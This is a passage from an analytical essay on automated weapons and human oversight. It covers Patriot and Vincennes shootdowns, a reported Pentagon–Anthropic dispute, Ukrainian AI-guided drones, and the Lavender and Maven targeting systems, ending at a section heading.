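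The inquiry blamed both the software and the preparations. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world but should have been narrower and based on what Iraq had. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a relayed link to its headquarters and a poor picture of the airspace. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

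The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, and accounts differ on how it was shot down. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, each became more confident because the others agreed, and the centre ordered the launch.

In Hawley's version, the machine played a larger part. After the Tornado, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the computer needed only a ready launcher to fire, and the first available one did. The interceptor found no missile where it had been sent and homed in on the jet instead. Hawley says that an Army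 board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement, which Hawley thought unfair. The Post reported that Central Command took no disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board described the operating procedure as "largely automatic" and said that operators had learned to trust the software. This procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only about one in 20,000 flights, but because real missiles were so rare, they made up 18% of all the times the batteries fired. The same arithmetic applies when people override very accurate software.

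The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley's team found that earlier tests had revealed the misclassifications, but little of this information had reached the crews, whose training emphasised routine drills over judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. They had become less able to catch the machine's mistakes, and critics of automation fear the same will happen to doctors.

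People had a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado and chose to fire, so the shootdown is a poor example of a machine killing without a human decision. It counts at least as much against relying on human approval as against automatic fire. On Hawley's account, the F/A-18 is a better example, because the launcher fired when nobody intended it to. The two accidents show that automatic fire can be reckless in a crowded sky but acceptable against missiles in an otherwise empty one, and neither shows that it was wrong against the nine real missiles.

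The army could have made the Tornado safer without slowing the response to a ballistic missile. It could have loaded the missing codes, narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and connected the battery to its headquarters. The greater danger of missing a real missile therefore doesn't justify omitting these steps. The MIT slides estimate that failing to launch at a real missile might lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people.

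Requiring approval did slow the response. After the second accident, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon to get permission first. Iraq happened not to launch any more missiles.

### The airliner that people chose to shoot down

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. After their radio warnings went unanswered, the captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

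The ship had Aegis, but people identified the target and decided to fire. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military signal. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what people saw. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat.

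Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is about ten times as long as a crew would have against one of the faster missiles first detected at 20 km. The Vincennes's crew, in the middle of a battle, still didn't have enough time to correct a false report, and they mistook the possible threat for an attack. They also knew what had happened to the Stark, whose crew had been slow to recognise an attack in the same waters 14 months earlier.

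This doesn't show that Aegis would have done better alone, because the outcome would have depended on the criteria people had chosen for automatic fire. If the crew had allowed it only against fast missiles near the surface, the ship would not have fired at an airliner climbing past 10,000 feet. The ship might have shot down the airliner sooner if they had allowed automatic fire at any approaching aircraft that failed to identify itself as friendly.

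The ship's displays also contributed to the mistake. The large screens in the control room didn't show altitude, so the crew had to compare readings on smaller displays to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to software development decisions made years earlier, often by contractors with limited input from the people who would use the software. The design of a display can therefore cause deaths even when a person makes the final decision.

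Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defence systems and several cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that automation has left operators with jobs that are both minimal and impossibly complex, and that armed forces have come to see this as normal. They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets, know the wider situation and be able to question the machine's choice in each case.

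Bode and Watts have shown that human supervision in the seconds before a missile hits is mostly an illusion, which is a strong reply to anyone who says that humans remain in control because someone is sitting at the console. Hawley makes the same complaint, and says that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. But if a ship had to satisfy Bode and Watts's conditions for every shot, it could not use automatic fire against a missile seven seconds away. The lack of real supervision doesn't mean the ship should hold its fire. Navies could instead admit that nobody is judging the shot and put more effort into deciding when to turn the automatic mode on.

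### Ninety seconds to stop a hypersonic missile

In 2026 missile defence became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

Emil Michael, the US under secretary responsible for military research and engineering, made the Pentagon's case in a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, he argued, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against something already attacking. He wanted AI for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned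 missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in orbit. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI might have to distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use.

Michael also says that Anthropic offered him exceptions for this scenario and for a laser defending a sleeping base against a drone swarm, and wanted him to call whenever he needed another. He is the only source for these claims. Pirate Wires reports that Anthropic called the characterisation "patently false", and that Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

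Anthropic's stated reason, as quoted by SecurityWeek, is that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Better models could remove that objection. Anthropic also said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August 2026 that a federal judge had ruled the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk unlawful. At the time, the government was likely to appeal, and a separate case was still before the appeals court in Washington.

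Michael and Anthropic could both be right, because he argues that a person would be too slow and the company argues that its product makes too many mistakes. A short deadline doesn't make a machine reliable, and it can make mistakes more dangerous because nobody has time to catch them.

Ninety seconds is also longer than the minute the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado. If an interceptor needed 60 of those seconds to reach the missile, someone would still have 30 seconds to approve the launch. Michael argues more convincingly that this person couldn't check which object is the warhead, so approval would add little.

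That is a good argument for automating the interception, but it doesn't show that the automation should use a general-purpose model like Claude. Phalanx has fired without approval since the 1980s using software built for one task. A newer model might be better at spotting decoys, and tests with realistic decoys could show whether it is. Michael's claim that the risk is low needs testing too. There are far fewer friendly craft in space than there were over Iraq, but the soldiers who shot down the F/A-18 also believed they were firing at a missile aimed at their own side.

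An exception for missile defence would cover Michael's scenario without allowing every lawful use. He objected to exceptions on practical grounds, because he couldn't predict everything the armed forces might need from AI over the next 20 years. It may be sensible to want a supplier to allow for unpredictable needs, but that is an argument about contracts, and the 90-second deadline doesn't support it.

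## Does the case for automatic missile defence extend to weapons that attack?

The case for automatic missile defence isn't enough to justify letting attacking weapons choose their own targets. A ship's crew under missile attack can't choose when to decide, but an attacking force usually can, because it picks the time and place and can often wait until it knows more. An attack is also more likely to kill people than shooting down a missile is.

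Supporters usually claim some mix of five benefits: the weapons keep soldiers safe, work when the enemy jams the radio, let one operator run many machines, act faster than the enemy and, on some accounts, would kill fewer people unlawfully. A benefit that remains when a person judges every attack may be a good reason to build the weapon, but it doesn't justify letting the weapon decide whether to attack.

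### Keeping soldiers out of danger

A pilot who flies an armed drone from another country can decide on every strike without going near the enemy. Crews flying the small drones used in Ukraine work close to the front, and Russian forces try to find and strike them before advancing, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre's description of drones as killing remotely at no risk to the operator is therefore too strong for these small drones.

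Autonomy would help such crews a little, because a crew that doesn't have to steer can leave after the launch. But distance protects them better, and a longer link lets them work from farther away while a person still makes the decision. Most of the gain in physical safety comes from taking the soldier off the aircraft, which armed forces did long before they considered automating the decision to attack.

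In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen builds on a principle that the philosopher Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend remote-controlled drones. Strawser held that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this to psychological risk, such as post-traumatic stress, and moral risk, which is the risk of being to blame for a wrongful killing. Drone pilots still face both, even when they work far from the fighting. Riesen argues that letting a machine choose targets would spare people both risks, if it followed the laws of war as reliably as a human-controlled drone does.

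Supervision would remove this benefit, since someone would again have to approve each killing. But Riesen's own example suggests that an army with time to convene a panel could get part of the benefit without automating anything, by having several people judge each case together. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three wanted men and three civilians, and asks whether one commander should decide or a panel of 11 ethicists, civilians and commanders should vote. He prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because he thinks blame, like pain, is worse when one person bears all of it.

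### When the enemy cuts the link

A jammer floods the radio frequencies that connect a drone to its pilot, so a drone that has to wait for approval over that connection can't attack.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes how Ukrainian crews get around jamming. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, a pilot had twice tried to hit warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding, but jamming stopped both drones. A second pilot, Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa pointed its camera at one side of a building, his navigator checked the image against a digital map, and they agreed it was the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself. It lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

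Lipa and his navigator had chosen the building and the moment to attack it before the link failed. The software only kept the drone on course, so it didn't replace them in the decision.

Most of the Ukrainian systems that journalists and analysts have described work in roughly this way. Ukraine has introduced dozens of them, some in thousands of drones, and says a human must make any decision to strike (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian regiment, says every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a large extent (UNIAN, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*). As a Ukrainian officer, he has an interest in saying this, but CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging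 AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also finds that these systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. The New York Times reported that, at the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

Once a pilot hands control to the drone, the main loss is the chance to call off the attack. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that lets a pilot lock a drone onto an object on the screen. Its range grew from 400 metres in the early version to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 100 kilometres an hour, that increases the final flight from about 14 seconds to 72, which is long enough for a civilian to walk up to the target. In a trial with a moving car, NORDA's test pilot repeatedly took back control at the last moment, which he couldn't have done if the link had been jammed. This loss matters, but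 it isn't new, since artillery shells can't be called back either.

The handover to the software matters more when the pilot's choice of target is vague. A pilot called Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that the developers had trained his system on images of cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he sets a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the software adjusts to the car. That helps when there is only one car, but if there are two, the software may choose between them.

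Guiding a drone by cable can sometimes protect it from jamming without giving up human control. Since 2024 both Russia and Ukraine have flown drones that trail an optical fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam. These drones can strike more than 30 kilometres away, and one Ukrainian model reaches about 40, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cables add weight and can snag, so they don't replace radio everywhere, but their spread shows that over these distances a pilot can often stay in control until impact despite jamming.

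Autonomous guidance has a clear advantage against targets hundreds of kilometres behind the front, which cable-guided weapons cannot reach. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged in July that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with autonomous guidance.

### When the weapon searches for a target

On long flights, the person may choose much less. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says an operator flies the drone until it reaches a designated grid square, where onboard computers take over navigation and targeting. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that its operator sends to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. He warns that a fault during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

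If the operator has chosen only an area and a type of target, the machine selects the particular object, and no person judges whether that object should be attacked. How much this matters depends on what else is in the area. One Ukrainian company has trained drones to find a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot. Someone who sends that drone to a refinery has largely decided what it will hit. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that drones which lost their signal followed planned routes and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. A parked bomber on a military runway is hard to confuse with anything civilian, but a van on a road could easily be civilian.

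The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, raised the same issue decades ago. It flies over a wide area looking for signals from air-defence radars, then dives into a radar and explodes. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars, and with two imaginary drones that could use the same sensor and software.

| Weapon | What the person chooses | What a targeting fault could do |
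|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A known or likely radar | Hit one wrong object near the intended target, within about 4.5 minutes |
| Harpy | An area where radars are likely | Hit one wrong object anywhere it can search in more than 2.5 hours |
| Drone that asks for approval | Each radar, after seeing an image | Send one missile astray before the operator stops further attacks |
| Drone that doesn't ask | An area to search | Hit wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

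Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty weapon can do before someone corrects it. The Harpy has a greater damage potential than the HARM, even if both have the same warhead, because it has more than 30 times as long to come across something it shouldn't attack. Someone launching a HARM can also consider whether that particular radar stands next to an apartment block, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only how likely this is for radars in the area.

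Human supervision would limit the Harpy. A radar crew that fears attack can switch its radar off, but the Harpy can circle for hours until the radar comes back on, even if it has lost contact with its own side. Scharre doubts that its communications link would always fail, though. A drone could send a picture of the radar and its surroundings over a fairly weak connection, possibly to people in a nearby aircraft. The case for removing people from the decision depends on even that connection being unavailable.

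### More weapons than operators

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and, UNIAN reports, hopes autonomy will let one person run many drones. Having a person supervise each attack reduces this benefit but preserves much of it, because flying and searching take far more time than deciding whether to attack.

Suppose each drone finds a possible target every 30 minutes, and an operator needs two minutes to judge it. If the targets appear at even intervals, one operator can handle 15 drones, whereas in Borysivka one drone required two people.

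Targets don't arrive evenly. If ten drones find ten targets at the same moment, the operator doesn't finish judging the last one for 20 minutes, and by then that target may have driven off. Waymo's remote staff had the same difficulty when the traffic lights failed in San Francisco. Sometimes one decision can cover the whole group. Ukrainian units already use software that lets several drones coordinate which will attack first and when, after a person has set the target. If the target is a military convoy on an empty road, the operator can judge the convoy and leave the rest to the drones. But ten separate groups of men in a town need ten judgements, so the army has to accept fewer attacks, find more operators or stop judging every case.

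### Speed, and how it could start a war

A ship under missile attack has to respond before the missile arrives, whatever other weapons the enemy has. But for attackers, much of the value of speed comes from being faster than the enemy. In a fight between two drone forces where the side that fires first usually wins and human approval takes ten seconds, a side that stops asking for approval gains a ten-second lead. If the other side does the same, the lead disappears, and both have lost the time in which someone might have noticed a mistake.

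Once both armies have automated, neither can safely return to human approval unless the other does too, so both may stay automated even if they would prefer not to. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An army that keeps human supervision loses the benefit of speed if its enemy has automated. If both armies kept it, they would lose little, but neither can easily check what the other's software does.

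A quick strike can save lives regardless of how fast the enemy's computers are, for example when a missile launcher comes out of hiding for three minutes before firing at a city. But three minutes may be enough for a person to approve the strike, particularly if a drone is already overhead and the crew knows what it is looking for.

Fast weapons could also draw governments into fighting they didn't choose. Scharre points out that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, since nobody can get it back. But a government might send a drone that can return to base to patrol a disputed border during a crisis without having decided to use force. If that drone may fire without human approval, it could start a war by attacking a target that would be lawful in wartime. Governments might still prefer it for such patrols because it risks no pilot and can defend itself when jammed.

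Financial markets have shown how quickly automated systems can react to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, as trading programs responded to a large automated sale and to each other's trades. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but two enemy armies have no authority above them that can order a similar pause.

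The comparison is suggestive, but there is little direct evidence about weapons. The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players hadn't intended. One game proves little about how real governments would behave. Still, an army that judges speed only by the engagements it would win ignores the outcome it would regret most, which is escalating a conflict by accident. An interceptor that can reach only a few kilometres from its ship is much less likely to cause that.

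### One flaw in every weapon

Copies of one weapon share its flaws, just as hospital software makes the same mistake wherever it runs. Scharre thinks this makes autonomous weapons dangerous even if each one makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

If 1,000 weapons each attack a wrong target on one day in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, there will be about one wrong attack a day, and more than ten on the same day will practically never happen. If the mistakes all come from one shared flaw, which a rare condition sets off on one day in 1,000, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 weapons attack wrong targets on the same day. A test that measures only the average error rate would give the same result for both fleets.

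Testing sometimes misses shared flaws of this kind. Scharre describes how the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters all shut down when they crossed the international date line on the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was foreseeable, but nobody had tested the software for it. In war, an enemy will also look for conditions that cause such failures, and can use the same trick against every weapon of the same design.

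People's mistakes aren't always independent either. According to the official account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot crews reinforced one another's error. Engineers can also correct every copy of a program at once, but only if they have found the fault and can still communicate with the weapons.

An operator who must approve each attack may miss the first mistake but see its result and refuse to approve another. The crew beside a missile-defence gun can also limit the damage by switching it off. An autonomous drone that carries several missiles and flies out of contact for 8 to 24 hours lacks this protection, even though it would be most useful there.

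### What an attack on people demands

To defend against missiles, a ship's gun has to recognise a fast object on a collision course, but the laws of war require much more of anyone who attacks people.

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. Clothing and weapons are an unreliable guide, because some fighters wear no uniform and some civilians own rifles. Civilians can also temporarily lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. A farmer laying a mine is a lawful target at that moment, but he probably isn't the next day, when he is back at his plough. An attacker therefore needs to know what a person is doing and sometimes what that person did earlier.

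Attackers must also spare anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to the Ukrainian drone above him that he wanted to give up. The Ukrainians watching the video understood his improvised gestures and decided to let him live. They dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to their lines. A drone that had locked onto him and lost its link to its operators would have killed him unless its software could recognise that he was surrendering.

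Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian harm it can be expected to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The likely deaths of two civilians might be acceptable if the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, and unacceptable if it is a single supply truck. A drone's camera may help count the civilians, but it can't show how much the truck matters, because that depends on the commander's plans and on how the battle has gone since the drone took off.

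Riesen replies that critics mistakenly picture the weapon as an agent that needs its own moral judgement, when it only has to carry out judgements that people have made in advance about what counts as surrender or how much civilian harm is tolerable. Whether a machine can do this reliably is a question for testing, not philosophical argument.

He is right that the approach needs testing, and it could work for some rules. An army could program a weapon not to fire when its sensors detect anyone who might be a civilian. The weapon would then rarely have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but it also wouldn't fire in most towns. If the army relaxes the rule to make the weapon useful there, it has to decide in advance how many civilian deaths each target justifies, without knowing how much the target will matter when the weapon finds it.

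### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that the machine doesn't have to be perfect, only better than soldiers, and that soldiers often behave badly. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unclear figure because waiting could get him killed. A robot can let the other side fire first, since an army can replace it. It also wouldn't act out of anger at a soldier's death or cling to what it expected to see. Clinging to expectations is one explanation for the Vincennes crew's mistake. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq that Arkin cites, about one in ten admitted hitting civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

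The survey is good evidence about soldiers but provides none about robots. Fear and anger explain some unlawful killings. Others result from orders, which a machine without those emotions would probably also carry out, or from honest mistakes about who is a fighter, which it could make constantly.

Much of what Arkin wants is also possible under human supervision. A remote pilot, like a robot, can hold fire without risking his life. Riesen makes a similar argument, that armies could use less lethal force if no soldier's life were at stake, but he concedes on the Blog of the APA that it applies equally to remote-controlled machines. Distance removes anger less easily than fear, but a machine could restrain an angry operator without replacing him.

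Suppose that a pilot, deciding alone, would wrongly attack 10 of every 100 civilians he has to judge, and a machine would wrongly attack 5. If the weapon fires only when both agree, it will attack at most 5, and fewer if the pilot catches any of the machine's mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would fall to 0.5. In practice the pilot may trust the machine too much, or the same image may mislead them both, so the gain would be smaller.

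If a human and a machine must both approve an attack, either can block a lawful one, and an enemy who escapes may kill someone later. This arrangement also can't be used when the communications link fails or there are only seconds to decide. But where it can be used, the aim of reducing unlawful killings is a stronger argument for a machine that can block an attack than for one that can attack without permission.

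### A Ranger's mistake in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, thinks soldiers should not hand decisions over to machines, even decisions that soldiers sometimes get wrong. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, and that his snipers and then his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

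Ramos's story is an unusual defence of human judgement, because in it human judgement failed. A machine with the same intercepts and reports might well have failed too, but that wouldn't show that people do better. Ramos accepts that software to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. So his experience supports giving a commander better advice, but his objection to letting the machine decide has to rest on something else.

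In close combat, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure in a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Ramos says that soldiers infer intentions from context, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and that more data and computing power won't close the gap. That last claim is a bold forecast, given how quickly AI has improved at interpreting images. For now, he has some support from a captain in the Ukrainian brigade that attacked the Borysivka warehouses, who told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

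Ramos makes an exception for places with little to confuse a machine, such as high altitude, the open ocean and controlled airspace. Scharre likewise thought in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, if no civilians were present and the army limited where and how long they operated. Missile defence and some attacks on ships and radars fit these exceptions.

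Better image recognition might widen the exceptions, but how far depends partly on how the enemy responds. A missile has to fly towards the ship and a radar has to transmit, so neither can do its job while hiding what the weapon looks for. A fighter, however, can put down his rifle, dress like his neighbours and pick the rifle up again later. Radar crews can set up decoy transmitters, but if a Harpy hits one in an empty field, only the weapon is wasted. A weapon trained to identify fighters disguised as farmers will also kill some farmers by mistake.

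## Does human approval of AI-recommended targets give real control?

An army that doesn't trust a machine to attack people by itself can have software propose targets and a person approve each attack. Israel and the United States both say they use AI in this assistive way. How much the person really decides depends on what approval involves, and the most detailed account of that comes from the war in Gaza.

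### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army was using a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for bombing. Their article, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024), relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI that generates targets.

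By their account, Lavender learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said the program marked about 37,000 people. One of them, whom the article calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

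About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their link to Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Someone still had to consider how many civilians the bomb would kill, but two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

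If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked 3,700 of them wrongly. The real figure could be higher, because a lower threshold brings in people with weaker links to the armed groups. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not the number of people killed by mistake. B. said the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking only that the target is male can't catch that error, so it leaves the program's error rate almost unchanged.

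The IDF (the Israel Defense Forces) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian.

| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Who verifies a target | An officer, in about 20 seconds (B. only) | An analyst, who must examine each target independently |
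| Errors | About 10% in an internal sample | No figure |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed allowance for junior militants | A separate assessment for every target |

The IDF also said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, who described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the presentation doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results during the war, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims without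 access to the IDF's systems.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's directives could also have required an independent examination that officers under pressure skipped. But the accounts conflict on whether the army itself waived that examination.

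The officers' accounts also don't fully agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs, but the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. Even if B. described his own work accurately, it is unclear how many attacks followed a 20-second check.

### What Maven does between the sensor and the commander

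The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies its development through interviews and observation of an exercise with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors, and image-recognition software highlights possible targets for analysts. Staff identify and locate the objects, narrow them down to lawful targets and rank them. The system then passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval and later stores the damage assessment.

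CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how military staff use the software. Maven marks a possible target in a video with a yellow box, and a person can confirm or correct the label. It suggests aircraft or other weapons for the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time to the target. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war, let staff ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

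If software like Maven collects the data, the same staff could examine each target far more thoroughly. Drew Cukor, the Maven project's first director, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But an army can also use the saved time to employ fewer people or attack more targets. The 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, and Probasco reports that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

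Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. In a statement quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the operation's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He didn't say there how long anyone spent on those decisions.

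On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November, so AI's role is not established. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing procedures.

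### How a target quota sets the time for review

Once a commander has fixed the number of targets and the number of reviewers, the average time for each review follows:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

The table assumes that ten reviewers are on duty around the clock, 1,440 minutes a day, and do nothing else. It applies this assumption to the pace of two real campaigns and to the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. The Gaza figure comes from OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), which reported more than 3,500 air strikes in the first two weeks of December.

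| Pace | Targets per day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, early December 2023 | 250 | 58 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Iran, average over 38 days | 342 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 24,000 | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

The figure of ten reviewers is an assumption. The real commands surely had more staff, and planners had probably examined many fixed sites in Iran before the war, although files prepared in advance can go out of date.

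To judge a target rather than accept the software's word for it, a reviewer would have to establish:

- what evidence links this person or building to the enemy, and whether the sources are independent or all go back to one phone
- how old the evidence is
- whether the target is lawful, which a police officer or civil defence worker usually isn't
- whether the person is there now
- who else is there, and how anyone knows
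- whether the military advantage justifies the likely civilian deaths
- whether another weapon or a later hour would kill fewer civilians

Spending two minutes on each of the seven questions would take 14 minutes, which is all the time one reviewer would have for a target at the pace of the first day in Iran. At 36 seconds per target, a reviewer would have about five seconds for each question. Specialists can share the work, but a commander still needs time to understand what they found.

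A quota also gives reviewers more work each time they reject a target. If a command needs 300 targets a day and its reviewers reject half of what the software proposes, they have to judge 600 proposals, with half as much time for each as they would have if they approved everything.

Most of the real campaigns left enough time for a proper review if enough people did it, so these figures don't prove that approvals in Gaza or Iran were hasty. They even suggest that B. spent only 20 seconds on each target by choice. He said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have given him eight minutes for each. He presumably had other duties, but another officer said that a junior militant wasn't worth the time.

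B. said that in Gaza the pressure came from superiors who shouted for more targets, not from an incoming missile. The commander of Unit 8200 argued in a 2021 book that people were a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. Careful approval defeats the purpose of software meant to remove that bottleneck, but only because of how many targets the army decided it wanted, and it could have attacked fewer.

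### Would a five-second minimum help?

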